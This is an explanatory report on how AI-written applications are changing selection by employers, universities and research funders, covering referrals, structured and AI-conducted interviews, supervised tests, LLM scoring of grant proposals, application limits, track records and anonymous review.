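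The blues' lead can also become permanent if people have to pay for their own training. A green who expects few referrals has less reason to pay for a qualification that employers may never notice. Bolte and colleagues consider a case where training succeeds nine times in ten. If it costs 1% of what a strong worker produces, the two groups end up level, but at 7.5% no greens train and blues keep their lead indefinitely. Employers would then be right that blues are better qualified on average, but only because greens expected to be overlooked.

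Employers can also draw the wrong conclusion from their own staff. In the example, the two groups of applicants are equally able, but 64% of the blues hired are strong, compared with 59% of the greens, because referrals let employers check more blues before hiring them. An employer that judges future applicants by its past hires would therefore mark greens down. But among people still in the open pool, only 33% of the blues are strong, compared with 43% of the greens, because employers have already hired more of the strong blues.

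### Who goes without

The models assume that people refer others like themselves, and Bolte and colleagues cite extensive research showing that friends tend to be similar in ethnicity, sex, age and income. They also cite many empirical studies, including one by Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, as evidence that relying on referrals can lead to unequal employment and pay between groups.

The evidence on family background comes from whole communities instead of individual hiring decisions. More unequal places tend to have less social mobility, but Bolte and colleagues report that in American data this relationship becomes insignificant once researchers account for friendships between richer and poorer people. One plausible reason is that people find jobs through friends, but such friendships could also change what people know about colleges or what careers they consider.

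According to Employ, referrals made up 12.0% of hires in software and technology, 4.6% in retail and 3.0% in hospitality. Someone without contacts will therefore find it easier to get a job in a hotel than at a software company, though the software job would usually raise their income more.

### Applicants whose records undersell them

A referral can also help someone who looks ordinary on paper. In the earlier weighting example, the credential had a precision of only 0.25 for newcomers and 1 for established applicants, and AI had cut the letter's precision from 2 to 0.25 for everybody. Suppose a very able newcomer and an equally able established applicant both score +2 on everything, and a referral has a precision of 2.

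| | Estimate without a referral | Estimate with a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Established applicant | 1.11 | 1.53 |

Referrals help most when an applicant has little other evidence to show. The referral raises the estimate for the newcomer by 0.76 and for the established applicant by 0.42, so the gap between them nearly closes when both have one. A newcomer with a referral ranks above an established applicant without one.

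But newcomers are also less likely to know anyone at the company. If only the established applicant has a referral, their lead grows from 0.44 to 0.86. Giving referrals more weight will help newcomers only if the employer also makes sure that some of them can get one.

### What an employer can change

Ignoring referrals altogether would be wasteful. In the example with blues and greens, employers get 500 strong workers if they hire at random and 618 if they use referrals, though they could do even better.

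| How employers fill the jobs | Blues hired | Greens hired | Strong workers hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Referrals first, then the open pool | 538 | 462 | 618 |
| The same, but one employee in five refers someone from the other group | 523 | 477 | 621 |
| Referrals first, then people who have never had one | 500 | 500 | 691 |
| Referrals first, then greens from the pool | 252 | 748 | 645 |

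The fourth policy, Bolte and colleagues' most original suggestion, is for a hiring platform that handles referrals to tell employers which people in the pool have never had one. In this example, half of those people are strong, while everyone still in the pool who has had a referral is weak. Choosing the never-referred first closes the gap in hiring, but only because half the applicants are strong and there are jobs for half of them. With other numbers, the gap would narrow but might not close.

 

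The policy works so well because employers in the model never reject a strong applicant. Real employers sometimes do, and if a platform marked people as already rejected, one employer's mistake would hurt their chances with all the others. A single employer also can't see who has been referred elsewhere. As a weaker version of the policy, it could consider its own referrals and then turn first to applicants who have no contact at the company.

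Favouring greens in the pool also finds more strong workers than choosing blindly, because more of the strong greens are still there. But in this example it gives greens three-quarters of the jobs, and it may be illegal.

A simpler option is for employers to separate referred and open applications and reserve a number of interviews for each. Referred candidates then compete only with one another for interviews, and so do candidates without contacts. Employers should reserve interviews, not jobs, so that everyone still has to meet the same standard to be hired. The right split depends on how well each group does once interviewed, which employers can check in their own records.

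Referral forms can improve the information selectors get. Juniper Square distinguishes a referral, someone the employee has worked with and can vouch for, from a "lead", someone the employee merely likes or thinks might fit. It vets referred candidates the same way as everyone else. A form could ask how the employee knows the applicant, what work they saw the applicant do, and whether the employee does that kind of work too. But counting only referrals from former colleagues would exclude anyone who hasn't yet had a similar job, so the form should also accept a teacher, a client or a volunteer's supervisor who has seen the applicant's work.

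Employers can also get referrals from more kinds of people. Juniper Square's recruiters meet with every new employee to go through their LinkedIn contacts. Another employer could use such a meeting to ask about able people outside the employee's university or previous company. It could also invite referrals from community colleges, training charities and former interns. In the example, having one employee in five refer someone from the other group cuts the blues' lead from 75 jobs to 45.

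Hiring more people from the group that lacks contacts has a lasting effect, because they go on to refer others. If the retiring generation had contained 400 greens instead of 300, employers would have hired 481 greens from the next generation instead of 462, without any further effort. But to begin with, some employers must pass over a referred blue they know to be strong and hire someone from the pool whose ability they are less sure of.

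Bolte and colleagues also found that a large push can temporarily backfire. When more people get referrals, employers check and reject more referred candidates, so the quality of the open pool falls. Employers may then accept mediocre referred candidates whom they would previously have turned down, most of whom are still blue. An employer that tries this should therefore keep tracking whom it hires through each route after the first year.

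## Relying on interviews and supervised tests

Many selectors now want to see applicants speak, write or solve problems without help. A structured interview, in which everyone answers the same questions, predicts job performance about as well as anything employers use, while an informal chat predicts it poorly. But accent, manner and the cost of attending can also affect the result of an interview. And since few selectors can interview everyone, the screening before the interview still decides much of the outcome.

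### What employers and universities have changed

One reason to meet applicants in person is that AI can now listen to the questions during a video call and display answers for them to read out. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round. In Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), a Manchester recruiter lists delays, filler phrases and unnatural language as signs of live AI help. These are also signs of someone speaking a second language, so an interviewer who relies on them could easily accuse honest non-native speakers.

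Tech Times UK also cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment, including unauthorised AI use.

Other employers have handed the first interview to AI. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links this to the number of applications. Employment Practices Solutions reports that about two-fifths of respondents in the Greenhouse survey said AI interviews had helped them find strong candidates they might have missed. More than half of employers had added an extra human interview, which slows hiring.

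Universities have fewer well-documented examples. The Associated Press reported in late 2025 that Caltech was using an AI to interview applicants on video about research projects they had submitted, and that faculty reviewed the recordings. *Artificial Intelligence is changing university admissions* (Suslova, 2026) describes video submissions and interviews as a growing trend, but it relies on staff at an online school and names no university that has added them.

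### How well each method predicts performance

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, the employer works out what the job requires, asks everyone the same questions and scores each answer on a scale written in advance. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, report that researchers have identified as many as 18 structuring features and that the average structured interview uses six. Two interviews that are both called structured can therefore be very different.

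*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises decades of research on how closely each method's scores match supervisors' ratings of job performance. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how many of every 100 Black applicants would pass a cut-off that 10 of every 100 white applicants pass, if both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

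| Method | Average correlation with performance | Correlation in a weak setting (the bottom tenth) | Black–white gap in scores, in standard deviations | Black applicants who pass, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 6.5 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| General mental-ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 1.9 |
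| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 | 5.5 |

An employer that hired the tenth of applicants who scored highest in a structured interview would get people about 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with 0.33 for an unstructured interview. The structured interview also has the smaller racial gap, so in this comparison the employer doesn't have to trade accuracy against diversity.

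A work sample, in which the applicant does a piece of the job, predicts job performance a little less well on average than a structured interview, but its accuracy varies less between settings. It also has a much larger racial gap in scores. It suits only applicants who already have the skills, so it's a poor choice for a job that teaches them.

Critics dispute these correlations. As with letters, results that cover only the people hired can understate how informative a method is. Earlier reviews made large corrections for this and arrived at 0.51 for structured interviews, 0.54 for work samples and 0.38 for unstructured interviews. Sackett and colleagues think the corrections were too large. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had usually chosen by some other method, so the range of scores had probably not shrunk much. *To correct or not to correct for range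 restriction* objects that there is too little evidence for this and that the shrinkage is greater for mental-ability tests than for personality tests. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) answer in *A reply to commentaries* that they support corrections wherever researchers have the information to make them, but most studies don't provide it.

This dispute matters most for mental-ability tests. Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones in both sets of figures. In *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) also found that structure made a difference, using data on 86,311 people. A bigger worry is that almost all this research predates live AI help. If applicants can read out an LLM's answers, a remote interview may predict performance less well than these figures suggest.

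### Tests that didn't reduce minority hiring

The effect of adopting a test depends on how the employer chose people before, so the racial gaps in the table don't show what it will be. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), David Autor and David Scarborough studied the firm mentioned earlier, a retailer with 1,363 stores whose personality test left the racial mix of its hires unchanged. After the test replaced informal screening, new hires stayed at least 10% longer, and the improvement was similar for minority and white workers.

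The managers' informal judgments probably already reflected the average difference between the groups, so the test mainly helped them pick better applicants within each group.

This result is encouraging for a selector considering replacing essays with a test, but it depends on the test being no more biased than whatever it replaces. It also comes from hourly retail jobs, where managers had probably met the applicants they were choosing among, so it may not apply to a university that has never met its applicants.

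### Class, race and disability in interviews

Interviewers can use unstructured interviews to look for people like themselves. The sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American banks, law firms and consultancies for *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012). More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. Fit often meant shared pastimes and experiences, which tend to vary by class. The study shows how this can disadvantage working-class applicants, but doesn't measure how many jobs they lose.

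Strong Black applicants may lose out when an employer replaces letters with interviews, even if interviewers aren't prejudiced. If interviews are much noisier for Black applicants, as Bartik and Nelson estimated, the employer will find it harder to recognise able Black applicants than equally able white ones, unless the letters were even noisier.

Interviewers can also give too much weight to a confident manner. Huffcutt and Murphy give the example of a technically excellent tax accountant who seems distant and loses out to a livelier but less capable rival. They argue that speaking ability is a fair criterion for a sales job but mostly a source of error when the work doesn't require it. Written scoring scales reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

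The medium seems to matter for autistic applicants. In *Seeing is Disliking*, Christopher Whelpley and Cynthia May compared people who watched recordings of mock job interviews with people who read the transcripts. Only those who watched rated autistic candidates less favourably than non-autistic ones. The raters were students, not recruiters, but the comparison suggests that the candidates' answers didn't cause the lower ratings.

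### Whether non-native writers do worse in speech

An applicant writing in a second language can look up words, revise and ask an LLM to correct the grammar, but in an interview they have only a few seconds to put an answer together. Huffcutt and Murphy count five mental steps in answering a question about a past experience, from understanding the question to putting the chosen memory into words. They warn that these steps can overload native speakers too. Someone who also has to search for vocabulary has less attention left for the answer.

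Listeners also react to the accent itself. Jessica Spence, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2022) pooled 27 studies in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* and found that raters judged candidates with standard accents about 0.47 standard deviations more hirable. With a gap of that size, if 10% of applicants with a standard accent passed a cut-off, only about 4% of the others would. These figures are rough, because experiments with recordings leave out much of what a recruiter knows about a real candidate. But the accent gap is larger than either racial gap for interviews in the table.

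Non-native writers probably do worse in speech than on paper, especially now that AI can fix their prose. Some will do better, such as people who learned English at work and speak it more easily than they write it. An employer could measure how speech affects scores by giving half its raters recordings of the interviews and the other half transcripts. If applicants with foreign accents score higher on the transcripts, the raters are marking down the accent or the delivery.

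Interviewers can reduce the disadvantage without making the questions easier. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest building up to an example through several short questions instead of asking for the whole story at once. An employer could also show the questions in writing at the start of the interview. Sending them days ahead would help nervous speakers but would also let everyone rehearse AI-written answers, so the interviewer would need to ask follow-up questions.

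### Supervised writing

A supervised writing task keeps the advantages of text while preventing applicants from handing the work to AI. It also removes accent and manner from the decision if the markers don't know who wrote what. It's most useful where the degree or job involves writing, because it is then a work sample.

Non-native writers still face a disadvantage in a supervised test if time is short or markers reward elegant prose. The test would be fairer if it supplied the reading material, allowed a dictionary and generous time, and had separate marks for argument and language. Applicants with disabilities may need a keyboard or extra time. A selector that discounted essays because their prose was no longer informative shouldn't make prose the main criterion again unless the work requires it.

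Banning AI can also make a work sample less realistic. If employees will use an LLM every day, the employer learns more by giving every applicant the same one and seeing how they use it. This tests their judgment about AI's output and doesn't favour people who can afford a better tool. A university that wants to know how well someone writes alone does need to ban AI.

### The cost of attending

The train fare to an interview or supervised test depends on where an applicant lives, and its burden depends on their income. The fare is no lower for abler applicants, whereas the signals in Spence's model are easier for abler applicants to acquire. Requiring attendance therefore selects partly for money and free time.

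Suppose a shop worker who earns $15 an hour gives up a day's pay ($120) to attend an interview, and spends $60 on travel and $80 on childcare. If one interview in five leads to an offer, each offer costs the worker $1,300 on average, which is more than two weeks' wages. An office worker who lives nearby and has paid leave might spend $20 on bus fares for five interviews. An applicant abroad may need a flight and a visa before receiving any offer.

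The employer can pay for travel and offer evening appointments, although refunds that arrive weeks later don't help someone who can't afford the ticket. It can also hold early rounds by video and ask only finalists to come in person. Universities with many foreign applicants could use supervised test centres or partner schools. Interviewing applicants abroad by video and everyone else in person would be cheaper, but it gives foreign applicants a different test and may invite more suspicion of them.

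### Recorded interviews and who drops out

A recorded interview requires no travel or agreed time. The applicant answers set questions alone, on audio or video, and a person or software scores the answers later. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested how applicants respond. In 2024 they advertised real programming, web-design and content jobs in the US and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps.

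When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part, but only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those in the top quarter by CV score, completion was 70% for the live interview and 40% for the recorded one, though only 94 people in total were invited to the live interview.

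Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but the group that only confirmed their interest had no such gap. Avery and colleagues found no similar difference by race.

In a separate experiment with 606 people in the same lines of work, participants thought recorded interviews were less fair and that employers invited more people to them. Both beliefs were associated with less willingness to take part. An employer that has invited few people could therefore encourage applicants by telling them so. Asking for audio instead of video would also help, since completion was 6 percentage points higher with audio.

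Avery and colleagues then had both professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool score the 1,019 completed interviews. The table follows two groups through the process. "Minority" here means mainly Black and Hispanic applicants.

| | Women | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All who completed the interview | 41% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 37% | 30% |
| AI tool's top quarter | 52% | 37% |

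The choice of scorer changed the shortlist more than the dropouts did. Women made up roughly 44% of the original applicants. Their share fell by about 3 points with the recorded format and by another 4 under recruiters' scores. The AI's scores instead raised women's share above its original level and lowered men's.

The result doesn't show that AI is less biased than people, because the tool read only transcripts while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. Recruiters who read transcripts might have produced a shortlist closer to the AI's.

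The AI's scores were better than the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or role a year later. Applicants the AI scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. But the AI's scores explained only about 2% of the variation. Getting a new job also depends on other employers' preferences, so it's an imperfect measure of ability.

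### Interviews conducted by AI

An AI can also hold a conversation. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants it was an AI. A human recruiter made each decision after reviewing the interview and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test.

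| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

The AI covered more of the planned topics, 6.8 on average compared with 5.5, which may have given recruiters more information. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the experiment ended.

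These applicants gained without anyone having to lose, because the firm hires everyone it considers good enough. A university with 500 places can't do that, so if AI interviews made every applicant look better, it would have to raise its standard, and only those who improved more than their rivals would gain.

The averages don't show which groups gained, but other results offer hints. In an applicant survey, about 3% of those interviewed by AI and 6% of those interviewed by a person felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and the 6% figure is based on about 20 complaints.

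Among applicants who came in person, recruiters also gave less weight to interview scores and more to language-test scores when deciding on offers if the AI had done the interviewing. The test covered reading and writing, so this shifted some weight from spoken to written English. That should favour people who write English better than they speak it.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Those who did had lower language scores on average than those who chose a person (3.14 compared with 3.37 out of 6). Perhaps people with weaker English felt less embarrassed talking to a machine, but they may also have chosen the AI because it could interview them sooner.

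Applicants elsewhere may be less willing. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reports that people who already have jobs are avoiding employers that use these interviews. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) ran an experiment on job applications for *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*. They found that using an LLM to evaluate candidates put people off applying, women more than men, even when a person was also involved. Yet the less competitive women, who applied least often, received the best evaluations of any group when AI alone judged the candidates.

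Speech recognition is a more direct risk for non-native speakers. In 2025, the Australian researcher Natalie Sheard highlighted one vendor's figures, which put the software's word error rate below 10% for native speakers in the US but as high as 22% for some non-native speakers. An AI that scores the transcript would then be marking words the applicant never said. In Jabarian and Henkel's study, recruiters could listen to the recording, which gave applicants some protection. The system also failed in 7% of AI interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. Employers should offer both groups another interview without penalty.

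### Two thousand applicants for 100 interviews

Interviewing 2,000 applicants for 15 minutes each would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Most selectors therefore interview only a fraction of their applicants. A programme with time for 100 interviews has to reject the other 1,900 some other way.

Suppose, as in the earlier weighting example, that half the applicants are newcomers who are as able as the rest but have less informative credentials. The programme ranks everyone by letter and credential and interviews the top 100. The table shows whom the programme invites and how many of the 100 ablest applicants it meets. In the last row, all 2,000 applicants also take a short supervised test that is as informative as an established applicant's credential and equally accurate for both groups.

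| | Established applicants interviewed | Newcomers interviewed | Of the 100 ablest, how many get an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative letters | 53 | 47 | 56 (26 newcomers) |
| Letters after AI | 71 | 29 | 37 (10 newcomers) |
| Letters after AI, plus a short test for all | 56 | 44 | 50 (22 newcomers) |

Once letters have lost most of their information, 63 of the 100 ablest applicants never reach the interview, and 40 of those 63 are newcomers. Even a perfect interviewer couldn't choose them, so a programme that improves its interviews without changing the first filter will still miss most of its best applicants. If some of the 100 interviews go to people with referrals, applicants without contacts have even fewer to compete for.

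A short test for everyone recovers much of the loss if people take it. If half of each group drops out regardless of ability, the programme meets only about 35 of the 100 ablest, slightly fewer than with no test. Newcomers still gain, because they make up about 16 of those 35, compared with 10 when there is no test. That gain shrinks if newcomers are more likely to drop out, perhaps because they have less time or expect to fail.

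*Better Together* (2025) compared ordinary CV screening with AI-led interviews as the first stage of selection for about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job. The final human interviewers didn't know which route a candidate had taken. Candidates from the AI route passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often, so the AI interview seems to have selected better candidates than CV screening did.

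An early AI interview takes little work for the selector, but it takes up applicants' time. If all 2,000 applicants spend 15 minutes talking to an AI, they give up 500 hours in total, and 1,900 of them get nothing in return. A programme that adds this step should keep it short and drop something else, such as a letter that selectors no longer trust.

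## Research grants: application limits, track records and lotteries

Research funders can interview applicants too, but an applicant can interview well and still propose an experiment that won't work. Funders still need experts to read the plans, and the surge in applications leaves those experts less time for each plan.

Funders have responded by limiting applications, relying on track records, hiding applicants' names and drawing lots. A limit on applications from universities reduced the share coming from the largest ones. Relying on past grants can turn early luck into a lasting advantage. Ethnic gaps tended to be smaller under anonymous review and lotteries, but the evidence is weak, and none of the trials reported results for non-native writers.

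### A plan as well as a signal

If an LLM suggests a better control group for an experiment, it improves the research itself, so a funder that marks down proposals for AI help may turn away better research. An employer who discounts cover letters runs less risk of turning away better applicants, because improving a letter doesn't make the applicant better at the job.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.24 between different reviewers' scores for 2,267 recent UK proposals. Members of the final panels agreed more, at 0.38. If a funder averages three reviewers' scores and funds the top 5%, a correlation of 0.24 implies that three other reviewers would choose only about a quarter of those proposals.

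UKRI is expanding distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. CRANE, an organisation that ran a UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity research, used AI to reject half the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, it promised to look at all of them again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

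Yusuf's results give a rough idea of how many strong proposals such a cull could reject. The scores from the best of the six LLMs tested had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. If a funder used that model's scores to reject half its applications, it would lose nearly three in ten of the proposals that reviewers would have put in the top 5%. The model, Gemma 3 27B, is small and far weaker than current ones, so a funder could probably do better today. But it would need to test a newer model on past applications first, as UKRI plans to do.

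### How proposals changed after ChatGPT

At one large American funder, researchers did better with the proposals in which they used more AI than with their other proposals. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 5,700 proposals from two large universities, which had sent them to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, or the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. They estimated AI use from the wording of the abstracts. Estimated use rose sharply from 2023, and proposals fell into two clusters, one with almost no sign of AI and one in which an LLM seemed to have changed roughly 10% to 15% of the text.

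Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same investigator. At NIH, a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use was about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than one at the 25th. They detected no difference at NSF. So neither funder's reviewers seem to have imposed the kind of AI penalty found at the master's programme. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may reward safe, workable projects and that AI helps researchers write proposals of this kind, but they didn't test this.

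Proposals with more AI use were also more similar to work the same agency had funded the year before. Among NSF awards, those with high use were about 5 percentile points less distinctive than those with low use. The wording alone doesn't explain this, because abstracts from 2021 stayed about as distinctive after an LLM rewrote them. But researchers may use AI more when writing up safe ideas.

We can learn little about newcomers from these results. Qian and colleagues don't compare junior with senior researchers, or native with non-native writers. Their method compares each investigator's proposals with one another, so someone who submitted only one proposal doesn't affect the estimate.

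AI also explains only part of the surge in applications. Proposals for the European Research Council's early-career grants had already risen by 13% and then 22% in the two rounds before the ERC widened eligibility, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Proposals for its grants for established researchers rose 37% in two years, but by the ERC's figures, the latest year's rise was only 3.9%. Applications for UKRI's Future Leaders Fellowships roughly doubled between the early rounds and February 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

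Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) estimates that the success rate for the ERC's early-career grants will fall from 8.8% to about 4.8%. Most of the fall comes from the extra applications, whatever caused them. The ERC also cut the number of grants from 421 to 373, as Daily Baltic reported, but with 421 grants the rate would still have fallen to 5.5%.

### Whose output rose, and what good prose now means

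Scientific papers give a better idea of who benefits from AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. It looked for signs of AI in the abstracts and compared authors who had started using it with similar authors who hadn't. Output among those using AI rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository.

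Paper output rose most for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% to 89%. It rose by 24% to 46% for authors with what the study classes as Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that AI most helps people who struggle to write in English, although a name is a poor guide to someone's first language. The figures may also be too high, because an author having a productive year has more papers in which a detector could find AI.

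Kusumegi and colleagues also measured how complex each paper's writing was, using the length of words and sentences. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to end up in a journal or conference if they had no signs of AI, but less likely to if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, particularly because papers from 2024 had only a few months to get published. The conference scores don't have that problem, which makes the result more convincing. But the study covers finished papers, and nobody has yet done a similar study of grant proposals.

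Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer judge work by its writing may judge it by the author's pedigree and institution instead. Non-native writers would then lose much of what they had gained from AI.

### Limiting applications per researcher

NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, but training and conference grants don't. The limit began with the deadline of 25 September 2025, and each application counts towards the year in which NIH's advisory council is due to consider it, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*. An application submitted that autumn could therefore count towards 2026. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*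 lists the policy as still in effect.

Under the same policy, NIH won't treat an application as the applicant's original work if AI substantially developed it. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* says the university's researchers must certify that AI didn't substantially develop theirs. Researchers could sign this falsely, as most applicants to the master's programme seem to have done with their declaration. The limit on the number of applications is much easier to enforce.

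In its Federal Register notice, NIH said it expected its limit of six applications a year to affect a "relatively small number" of investigators. In *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*, Almeida (2026) reports from NIH's notice that one investigator had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Investigators who submit that many probably run large laboratories, and a researcher applying for a first grant is unlikely to need more than six attempts a year. Early-career and less well-known applicants should therefore gain slightly, because they face fewer rival proposals from the same few people. But a limit that affects few people can't save reviewers much time.

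The limit could hurt junior researchers in two ways. A jointly led project counts towards each leader's limit, so a senior colleague who has used up all six applications can't co-lead a junior one's project. The limit also counts an application for a small grant the same as one for a large grant, which is hard on people who piece together their funding from small grants. At Cambridge, women tend to apply for smaller grants than men, according to the Bennett School's *I3GF Briefing note* (2025). Six applications a year are probably enough for most of them, but one or two might not be.

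These conclusions are all inferred from the rules. NIH doesn't seem to have published data on who submitted fewer applications because of the limit, or who won the money instead.

### Letting universities choose who applies

A funder can instead limit how many applications each university may submit and let the university choose which ones to put forward. UKRI did this for its Future Leaders Fellowships, an early-career scheme, in the round that opened in June 2022. *Inclusive selection and support for the Future Leaders Fellowship scheme* (Jonsas and Mellors-Bourne, 2023) found that universities and research institutes submitted about half as many applications as in the previous round, down from 699 to 344, although about as many institutions took part.

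Applications fell most at the largest universities. University College London, Oxford and Warwick each submitted at least 20 fewer. The Russell Group, an association of large research universities, submitted about 170 applications, down from about 390, and its share of the total fell from 56% to 46%. Universities that gained the title since 1992 also submitted fewer, about 65 instead of 85, but their share rose from 12% to 18%.

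A bigger share of applications may not mean a bigger share of fellowships. In the first six rounds, UKRI funded 22% of the Russell Group's applications and only 8% of those from newer universities. Jonsas and Mellors-Bourne had no results for the round with the application limit.

The limit barely changed the mix of applicants by sex or ethnicity. Women submitted 47% of applications, up from 45%, and people from ethnic minorities submitted 22%, up from 21%. But these figures cover only the people universities put forward, so they don't show whether internal selection was fair to those who weren't chosen.

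The selectors are mostly senior academics. A university typically asks for a short expression of interest, and then a panel in the department, faculty or central administration picks the nominees. The University of Birmingham's *Inclusive Demand Management Guidance* says experienced academics are often needed to judge who could win. Many universities told UKRI they tried to balance these panels by sex and discipline, but far fewer did so by ethnicity or career stage.

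Panel members may well know the applicants, so this stage has some of the strengths and weaknesses of a referral. They may recognise an able researcher whose work outsiders haven't heard of, but they may also favour colleagues they see every day. Hiding names doesn't help much at small universities, where everyone knows everyone else, according to *Gathering Good Practices for Inclusive University Selection Processes* (2025) from EPSRC, the part of UKRI that funds engineering and physical sciences. Researchers without a university post can't compete if only institutions can apply.

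Jonsas and Mellors-Bourne point out that internal selection based on written documents can disadvantage non-native English speakers. LLMs should have reduced this disadvantage since 2022, but many universities were already adding interviews or pitches, which may disadvantage the same applicants in a different way.

Application limits give researchers at less well-known universities a better chance of being considered, but some researchers at famous ones lose the chance to apply. Few universities collect data on the people they turn down, so it is unknown whether early-career or non-native researchers lose out inside a university. Funders that limit applications could require this data from universities that take part.

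### Relying on track records

A researcher's earlier grants and papers took years to accumulate, so they're harder to produce with a chatbot than a proposal is. But they also reflect luck, and early success tends to bring more success, a pattern known as the Matthew effect.

*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, compared recent PhDs who narrowly won a grant from a Dutch programme with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups had almost the same review scores, and there is no reason to think that one was much abler than the other. Yet over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as those who had just missed, a difference of about €180,000.

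Bol and colleagues found no evidence that better research, paid for by the first grant, explained the gap. Having won a grant seemed to help in itself. Part of the gap also arose because the near-losers applied less often afterwards.

These data are from before LLMs, and the effect could be larger now. If reviewers trust the text less and the CV more, as employers on Freelancer.com did with letters and reputation, a researcher who narrowly misses a grant at 30 will be at a greater disadvantage at 40. Early-career researchers lose as a group because they have shorter track records, and those who were unlucky the first time lose most. Non-native writers may lose too, if they missed out on grants because of weak English before AI could fix it, but nobody seems to have measured that.

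There is a similar pattern by ethnicity. Times Higher Education's *Ethnicity grant-awarding gap widens with age for EPSRC applicants* (2025) describes an analysis of nine years of awards, in which the gap in predicted success rates between white and ethnic-minority applicants was about 3 percentage points among those under 36 and 8.3 points among those aged 36 to 55. Small early disadvantages that build up would produce a widening gap, but the two age groups are different people, and the older ones may have faced more discrimination when they started out.

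A study of 70,000 applications to eight funders found no clear difference between men's and women's success rates, according to RoRI, an institute that studies research funding. Only 36% of the applicants were women. If women apply only when they have a stronger case, equal success rates could still hide some bias against them.

Some UK universities have introduced "narrative CVs", in which applicants describe their contributions instead of just listing papers and grants. These could help people who have taken career breaks. But an LLM can write a narrative CV too, so reviewers should ask for claims they can check.

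Trattner and LaRosa argue that funders need a way to support a good question before the researcher can put together a competitive application. A funder that wants to give readiness more weight could pay for some of the groundwork, such as building a dataset, through smaller applications that don't require preliminary results.

### Hiding applicants' names

Anonymous review prevents reviewers from rewarding famous names. EPSRC tried it in its New Horizons scheme for speculative research, which attracted 1,203 applications in 2020 and 770 in 2021. In the first round, the reviewers and the panel judged proposals without knowing who had written them. The panel then learned the names and considered whether each team could deliver, but didn't change any rankings.

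White applicants still did better than others, but in the first round the gap was significantly smaller than in EPSRC's ordinary grants in the same fields, according to UKRI's *EPSRC ‘New Horizons’ funding opportunities* (2025). The gaps by sex and disability were also slightly smaller, but chance could explain this. In the second round, which was anonymous only at the outline stage, none of the differences from ordinary grants was significant.

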